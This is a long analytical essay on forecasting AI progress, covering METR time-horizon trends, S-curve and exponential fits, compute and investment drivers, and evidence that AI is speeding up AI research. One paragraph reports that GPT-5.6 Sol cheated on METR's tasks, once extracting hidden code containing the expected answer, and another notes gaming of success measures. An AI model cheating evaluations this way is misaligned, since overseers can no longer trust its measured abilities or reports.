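Witkin also doubts the pace of gains on the tests. He argues that the errors in the human times probably vary by task, because expertise may shorten long tasks much more than short ones. Suppose an expert needs half as long as METR's engineers for a one-hour task but a tenth as long for a 40-hour one. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-6 Astra's forty would then become a rise from half an hour to four hours, and the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.6 months to 6.3. Any forecast would need a serious correction, but growth would still be fast.

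### Passing the tests and doing the job

OpenAI's classifier checks whether the agent did what the researcher wanted, while most benchmarks check only whether the code works. METR examined this difference in August 2025 by giving an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR reviewed all of the work on each task, none of it was ready to be added to the project. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that was hard to maintain.

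Those faults matter less than code that doesn't run, and a maintainer could fix some of them quickly. But a company relying on the 38% figure would have expected seven finished jobs and received none. The study is good evidence that automatic tests overstate how much work is finished, but it covered only one model, now very old, so it can't show how fast the difference is shrinking.

METR's time-horizon study rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as whether a single mistake is costly or the situation changes while the agent works. Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But METR also found that success on the messier half had been rising at a similar pace to success on the rest. This is only modest support for the idea that messy work follows the same trend from a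 lower starting point, because the models tested came out before mid-2025 and even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

### From finished tasks to faster projects

An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks saves less than half of the work. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and needs 20 minutes to describe it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, she does the task herself. At March's success rate of 23%, she saves about 12% of her time on average, and at October's 46%, she saves 35%. If checking takes an hour and a half, she loses time even at October's rate. The time saved therefore depends as much on how long checking takes as on the agent's ability.

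The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued more broadly in September 2026 that automating tasks doesn't speed up outcomes in proportion. A project also includes work that agents can't do, and it can't finish until that work is done. If agents do half of a project ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

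OpenAI accepts much of this. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its measures of agent activity. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although some parts of the process are becoming automated.

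The gains on individual tasks can still be real. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Of 101 people OpenAI surveyed, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and every respondent worked with a company that sells such agents. Even so, their answer would be hard to explain if the agents succeeded mostly on tests. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' poor judgement and about "AI slop", careless output that somebody else has to sort out.

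Mathematics shows how work can pile up at the checking stage. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check, which research code and experiments usually lack.

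## Does an S-curve fit the record of AI progress?

Rapid growth in METR's time horizons doesn't rule out a plateau, because an S-curve also looks exponential at first. In February 2026, Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made the most explicit attempt to show that an S-curve already describes AI progress. They fitted a logistic function to the time horizons and concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear." Their curve matched the past closely, but its ceiling was far too low. That error doesn't prove that growth is exponential, and a weaker version of their argument is still hard to refute.

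### One S-curve through fifteen models

METR's 2025 paper considered an S-curve but set it aside because, according to Ge and colleagues, the fitted inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer data, fitting a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If they were right, growth had stopped speeding up eight months before their paper came out.

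They compared curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the measured horizons and the curve. The square root gives a rough typical miss, apparently in minutes. The table also includes three curves that combine separate terms for reasoning and for base ability, meaning what a model can do without reasoning. (A spline is a flexible curve assembled from several pieces.)

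| Curve | What the researchers fitted it to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | Horizons | 27 | 5 min |
| Two S-curves combined | Results on tasks | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 min |
| Two splines combined | Results on tasks | 512 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials combined | Results on tasks | 2,875 | 54 min |

The S-curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Suppose a curve gives half the measured horizon for both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). After squaring, the second error counts about 1,000 times as much as the first, though the two would count equally on the logarithmic scale that METR used. Missing just one of the 15 models by 71 minutes would be enough to produce the exponential's whole error of 340.

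Measuring the error in minutes is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many hours of work an agent will be able to do next year. But Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve to minimise this error, while METR chose its exponential to minimise a different one.

In the last row of the table, the combination of two exponentials has eight times the error of METR's single exponential. It could have matched METR's curve, because it becomes a single exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero. The large difference in error must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the two curves.

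The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and an extra number nearly always improves the fit to the data used to choose it. Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same 15 models they had fitted it to. They acknowledge these problems and write that the comparison with METR's exponential "is not rigorous". Epoch AI avoided this weakness in its study of acceleration by scoring curves on later results, but it didn't test a smooth curve that levels off.

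### A ceiling of about 200 minutes

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on 6 June 2025. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. A curve that passes between them is at about 100 minutes in early June, which gives a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 173 minutes, so the curve left almost no room for further growth.

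Claude Opus 4.5 set the next record. METR estimated its horizon on the same tasks at 289 minutes, about 45% above the ceiling, and published the result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. That result alone couldn't refute the curve, because its confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included values below the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR added it eleven days after the paper's date and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours, according to Cotra. METR had changed its tasks by then, and the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.2 hours, still just under the lower bound for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is twelve times the original ceiling.

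METR's exponential also predicted badly. Its error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was at most 71 minutes, so it must have predicted a horizon of between 102 and 244 minutes for that model. Doubling every seven months from there gives 5 to 12 hours in September 2026, far below GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. Ge and colleagues were right to distrust that exponential, but the horizon grew faster than it predicted.

### Why early measurements can't fix a ceiling

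METR says on its time-horizon page that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

Suppose an agent's time horizon is 1 hour and at first doubles every four months. The table shows what happens with a ceiling of 100 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours and no ceiling at all:

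| Years from start | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 84 | 339 | 512 |

After one year, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the horizon by only 6%. That gap would be too small to detect, because the upper end of METR's newer interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times its lower end. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times makes such intervals another 14% wider. Even the gap after two years, 39 hours against 60, would fit inside an interval that wide. The curves separate clearly only in the third year, after the lower one has passed its inflection point.

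Working backwards from a measurement to a ceiling makes this even clearer. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting horizon and the initial growth rate exactly, and measures the horizon once, after a year. A result of 7 hours implies a ceiling of 49 hours, 7.5 hours implies a ceiling of 105, and 8 hours implies no ceiling. Real forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate from the same noisy data. Measuring more models helps, but METR tests them on the same tasks, so a mistake in those tasks can affect many of the estimates.

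METR's reply also weakens its earlier argument, because if fitted ceilings are this unstable, the 2025 finding that the inflection point lay far in the future was unreliable too. The absence of a slowdown also isn't good evidence that the ceiling is distant. In the example, growth towards the 100-hour ceiling looks almost perfectly exponential after one year, although the inflection point is only about 15 months away.

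### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues' second model includes an explanation of why growth should slow. They argue that base ability grew exponentially while developers scaled up models and data, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much. Reasoning training arrived in time to keep overall growth going, but it will level off as well. Their formula is

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

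Base and reasoning are both logistic functions of the release date, each with a ceiling of 1. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training, and γ1 and γ2 set the scale. If base ability alone gives a horizon of 30 minutes and γ2 × reasoning equals 3, the full horizon is 30 × (1 + 3) minutes, or two hours. The researchers multiply the two parts because reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes that model's abilities more useful. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

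They also prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which several equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then at a falling percentage rate until the last one, and then levels off.

For example, suppose three components each grow 2.7-fold a year in their early phase. Together they grow about 20-fold a year. Once the first has levelled off, the other two give 7.4-fold growth, and the last one alone gives 2.7-fold. Growth stops when that one levels off too.

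The plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of S-curves. A fourth S-curve would keep the total growing, as jet engines did for the airspeed record. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the idea that progress will stop without significant breakthroughs is "baked into" their model. A forecaster therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether another breakthrough is coming.

The simplified model in the theorem also conflicts with METR's data. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, so the growth rate of a product of logistic curves must fall too. But growth in the time horizon sped up. The horizon doubled every seven months over 2019 to 2025, and in less than four months since 2024. The fitted formula allows growth to speed up because of the "1 +" in the brackets. The bracket stays close to 1 while reasoning is weak and starts to grow quickly only when reasoning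 improves. The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it provides little support for the model that Ge and colleagues fitted.

The date for base ability also looks doubtful. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell slowly until early 2026, as the model implies it should, but then began to fall about seven times as fast. A single S-curve can't speed up again after its inflection point. Loss isn't the same as ability, and these are one company's figures, but they suggest that base models still had considerable room to improve.

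### Whether growth turned in June 2026

The second model's projection could at least be checked against later data. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

METR's tests in June couldn't show whether growth had begun to slow. Three days after the predicted inflection point, METR published a result for Claude Mythos 5 that had no upper limit. Later that month METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If reclassifying such runs changes a model's horizon considerably, an evaluator can't use that horizon to detect a change in the pace of growth.

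The November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon looks too high for the second model. We can estimate that model's ceiling roughly without knowing all its fitted numbers. At the June 2026 inflection point, reasoning is at half its maximum and base ability is above half, so the ceiling is at most four times the horizon at that point. METR's exponential, which the model was following, had reached between about four and nine hours by early July, which puts the ceiling at 36 hours at most. If base ability had already levelled off, as Ge and colleagues believed, the limit is 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is well above 18 but only slightly above 36, and the change of tasks could account for that small difference.

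The inflection date is harder to rule out. The table compares METR's newer estimates with two curves chosen afterwards to fit them. One is an S-curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2026 and a ceiling of 60 hours, and the other is an exponential that doubles every 3.7 months. All figures in the table are in hours.

| Model | Measured horizon | Confidence interval | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
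| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 | | 42 | 40 |
| Forecast for June 2027 | | | 58 | about 200 |

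Both curves stay inside every interval in the table. They start in 2025 because neither fits the slower growth before then. The S-curve isn't a serious forecast, because the only reason to assume a ceiling of 60 hours is that it matches these numbers. But its fit shows that growth could have passed an inflection point in June 2026 without showing in the measurements. At the end of 2026 the S-curve will be at about 52 hours and the other curve at about 76, still too close for one measurement with a wide interval to tell them apart. A model measured at 200 hours in the summer of 2027 would rule out this S-curve, though not one with a higher ceiling.

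### Scott Alexander's criticism and the modest claim

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put Ge and colleagues' prediction first in his collection of wrongly predicted slowdowns. He reproduced a chart showing that the next model released after their analysis was already off their curve. He argued that every exponential trend has to end eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyses it.

Alexander thinks that anyone who predicts an early end to the AI trend should either model the causes of progress, such as the growth of data centres and better algorithms, or admit ignorance and use Lindy's Law. Counting from 2019, that rule gave a 22% chance that the trend would end within two years. The simple S-curve fails his test because it uses only dates and horizons. The second model proposes a cause but has no independent estimate of how far reasoning training can go.

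Lindy's Law is less of a problem for Ge and colleagues than Alexander implies, because they argue that reasoning models started a new phase of growth. If that phase began with o1-preview in September 2024, the same rule gave a chance of about 55% in May 2026, when Alexander wrote. The rule can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which trend to apply it to.

Alexander also treats the curve as a prediction of the likely future, although Ge and colleagues write that they don't aim to provide a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile existing exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. In the later version for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, they keep the disclaimer and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. But its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a much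 stronger claim than the analysis supports, and readers could fairly take it as a statement about AI progress rather than a warning about forecasting methods.

The modest claim, that METR's data couldn't establish which curve AI progress was following, has better support elsewhere. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis that includes models up to GPT-5.2, fitted four shapes to ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Two others could curve upwards, and the fourth levelled off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts for when the horizon would reach one month were very different:

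| Shape of ability over time | Average forecast for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 |
| Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never |

This comparison is fairer than the one between 27 and 340, because the reanalysis fitted every shape to the same results by the same method. It also estimated how well each shape would predict results left out of the fit. Those results come from the same period as the rest, so the estimates can't show which shape will best predict future models' results.

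The reanalysis gives no positive support for a slowdown either. The power law could fit growth slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster growth. The record was compatible with a curve that has a ceiling but did not require one.

Naam's figures on real work don't support the stronger claim, because slower growth on a more realistic measure isn't a plateau. Slower growth would still be a good reason to revise forecasts based on METR's tests.

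Growth could also remain exponential even if reasoning gave progress only a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the early 2026 data, forecasts that the current tenfold yearly growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Before 2024, the horizon grew about threefold a year. If growth returned to that pace, a 40-hour horizon would still reach about 360 hours in two years.

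## What could bend the curve, and when?

Curves fitted to past results can't show when AI progress will slow down, so forecasters also look at what drives it: money, chips, power, data and better methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines these into effective compute, which is the computing power available for training multiplied by how efficiently developers' methods use it. Over roughly the past decade, the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in AI hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency at least threefold. Multiplied together, these rates mean effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year.

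Under a scaling law, every tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar gain, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The table shows how far the pace would fall if some inputs stopped growing. It has two versions because Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

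| Inputs that keep growing | Yearly growth (algorithms 3-fold) | Pace | Yearly growth (algorithms 6-fold) | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, hardware and algorithms | 11-fold | 100% | 23-fold | 100% |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 62% | 9-fold | 71% |
| Investment and hardware | 3.8-fold | 55% | 3.8-fold | 42% |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 45% | 6-fold | 58% |

If investment stopped growing, progress would slow by about a third, which is far from a plateau. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a frozen budget would also slow their work on algorithms.

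### Money, chips and power

Investment is the input that most obviously can't keep growing at this rate. Obegi estimated that training a leading model cost $500 million in early 2026. If the cost kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030 and $760 billion in 2034.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, expect total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Spread over 2026 to 2030, $10 trillion is $2 trillion a year. They discuss whether borrowing on this scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that earn little from AI. A debt crisis could therefore end the growth in spending while models were still improving as fast as ever.

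So far, revenue has grown faster than investment. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic, which has been growing tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company has sped up. At these rates, combined growth can never exceed tenfold a year, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

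Companies can also train larger models without buying more chips by moving chips from serving customers to training. The two Patels expect such a shift as AI gets better at AI research. A company that raised training's share of its computing power from 30% to 90% would triple its training compute, but it could do that only once.

Building a power station takes longer than ordering chips, so a lack of electricity could delay data centres that a company can already afford. Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in energy production and in gigawatt-scale data centres (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then.

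### Data and better algorithms

Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet, and a shortage of new text could slow pre-training. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of human writing isn't a strict limit. In experiments with small models, Patel and Han found that better data contributed more to progress in pre-training than better model designs did. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel explains that the public data sets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that models produce for training. Filtering has an obvious limit, since a developer can remove a bad page only once, but nobody has established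 a similar limit for synthetic data.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power developers need to reach the same performance. At Ho and colleagues' rate, if a model takes 36 days to train on a given set of chips, matching its performance on those chips would take six days a year later and one day the year after that. The older threefold estimate comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked the computing power needed to match a well-known 2012 system. Genewein and colleagues attribute these gains largely to many small changes. If so, the trend doesn't depend on a rare breakthrough like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

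Efficiency gains may depend on growing computing power, though. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes methods that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and 4-fold at 10^25. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would no longer get this extra benefit, and measured efficiency would improve more slowly.

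Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so larger scale can't account for much of the measured gain. He is guessing about how the companies measure it, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time catch-up

One argument for a slowdown is that the fast progress since 2024 is temporary. Developers at first used only a small share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total training compute. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

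Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning rises from 1% of it to 50% in two years:

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 400 | 7% | 28 | 28-fold |
| 2 | 1,600 | 50% | 800 | 29-fold |
| 3 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 4-fold |
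| 4 | 25,600 | 50% | 12,800 | 4-fold |

If each doubling of this compute brings a similar gain, reinforcement learning delivers about 2.4 times as much progress per year during the catch-up as it does afterwards. Progress can therefore slow in year 3 without reaching a ceiling.

The shares in the table are invented, and not knowing the real ones is the biggest gap in the argument. AI companies don't routinely publish how they split training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers are in year 1 or year 3 of the table.

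Timing gives the argument some support. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster at least 18 months before coding models could help AI researchers much. He dates that help to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, from autumn 2025. AI assistance therefore can't explain the 2024 acceleration, but the growth of reinforcement learning can.

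The early 2026 analysis that forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 relied on this argument and expected METR's time horizon to go back to doubling every seven months. If that had happened in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, the record would have been about 24 hours in September. METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and if its true horizon was 20 hours, doubling every seven months would also give 40 hours in September. The latest data make a slowdown in 2026 less likely but don't rule it out, and the forecast also allows for one in 2027.

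OpenAI's pre-training loss is a bigger problem for the forecast. Cotra and Denain found that it fell much faster from February 2026. Reinforcement learning can't have caused this because, as Kaplan points out, it has no effect on pre-training loss. The faster fall may have been another kind of catch-up, if gw is right about OpenAI's delay in scaling up pre-training. A series of temporary boosts can keep progress fast for years if each new one arrives before the last runs out.

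Even if the forecast is right, the gains would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, the time horizon would be about eleven times as long as it would have been at the slower rate, and later growth would continue from there.

### METR's study of Anthropic

AI could also bend the curve upwards by speeding up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was already doing this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

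METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

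The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration never happened.

Which Anthropic models are included also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that account much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

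METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI contributed 0.72 of the rise from 1 to 1.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, so without AI's help the company would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

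The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and other material. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

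Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding rests heavily on the redacted material. METR's independence gives it some weight, but much less than published data would.

The speed-up may also have begun before METR found it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

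### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, efficiency has to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the overall pace, which is within Cotra's range of two to three. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

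research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and the figure of ten depends heavily on the formula. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough. Cotra's argument also implies that AI has to help researchers more every year just to hold progress at the faster pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would gradually fall back towards the old rate.

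Six weeks before METR published its findings, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback between better AI and faster research was far too weak to cause runaway progress. He estimated that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows what this means. Suppose every improvement in AI helps researchers to make a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large as that. The total is

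1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 / (1 - r)

as long as r is below 1. At r = 1 each improvement produces another of the same size, and the process sustains itself. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI's help adds only 11% to 25% to what researchers would have achieved anyway.

METR's findings suggest that Naam's estimate was too low, at least for Anthropic. In the same simplified picture, doubling the pace requires an r of 0.5, which is well below 1, so a doubling isn't evidence that runaway progress has started. What happens next depends on whether r rises as models improve or falls as research gets harder. Naam expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

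Each cycle of even a strong feedback loop takes time, because somebody has to train and test each new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much this generation time matters. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months, and the successive improvements are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on. Growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date. For capability to become infinite by a fixed date, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into one year. No real process could do that, and Genewein and colleagues note that obstacles usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before then. They add that nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

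### A rule for forecasting in ignorance

Some forecasters don't trust any of these causal models. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which uses only the trend's age. It assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will end within two more years only if more than 7/9 of its life is over, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. There is a 50% chance that less than half its life is over, so the median forecast is that it will last seven more years.

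This is the simplest case of a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age x is 7/x. Alexander also writes that a trend should last "on average" as long again as it already has, which isn't quite right for this version, because a few trends last so long that the average remaining life is infinite. The median is seven years. For the average to be seven years, the chance of surviving to age x has to be (7/x)², and the chance that the trend ends within two years is then 40%. The rule itself gives no reason to prefer either version.

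The choice of start date has an even larger effect. The table applies the simpler version in December 2026:

| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest training runs | About 10 years | 17% | 10 years |
| Time horizons since GPT-2 | 7.8 years | 20% | 7.8 years |
| Progress since the first reasoning models | 2.2 years | 47% | 2.2 years |
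| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | 10 months | 71% | 10 months |

Alexander counts from 2019, but he defines the rule as measuring the time from a trend's last change of shape to its next. For most of Epoch AI's measures, the last change came with reasoning models in 2024, so the third row fits his definition better. A change of shape can also be an acceleration, so 47% isn't the chance of a slowdown, let alone a plateau.

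The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People debate a trend when it is doing something remarkable, and it may then be nearer its end than it would be at a random moment. The rule is a useful check on anyone who feels certain that growth is about to stop, but the known growth of spending and data centres is better evidence about the next two years.

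### What the forecasters assume

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel gave up his view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

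His main reason is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 it struggled with high-school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems each with a $1 million prize. He thinks AI research is in one respect easier to automate than mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while an AI company only needs a method that works and can test it by measuring the loss on text the model hasn't seen.

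One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can improve without gaming it. METR's tests partly support her, since Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Patel replied that general advances show up on many measures at once, such as how fast a model masters a new video game. Gaming all of them together would be harder.

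Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed two forecasters who disagree about how far research can get without more computing power. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself explosively using a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects automated researchers to overcome current models' need for huge amounts of data.

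Even Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, doesn't expect a plateau. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect another year of rapid growth, so a halt in spending would be a better test of their disagreement. If money for new chips ran out in 2028, progress should slow markedly on Erdil's view, while on Kokotajlo's, automated researchers could keep it accelerating with existing chips.

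## Is the spread of AI use levelling off, and what would that show?

A levelling off in use could slow AI progress, because AI companies can keep paying for chips only while investors expect customers. But the number of users tends to follow an S-curve whether or not the technology improves, so a levelling off is weak evidence that the technology has stopped improving, though people often read it that way.

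### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The economist Zvi Griliches published the classic study of adoption in 1957, on hybrid corn, which yielded more than the older varieties. He fitted a logistic function to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each American state. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% in about four years. Alabama's reached 10% more than a decade after Iowa's and then adopted it more slowly. Griliches attributed the late start to seed companies, which bred first for the regions where they could sell most, and the slower spread to smaller gains per farm.

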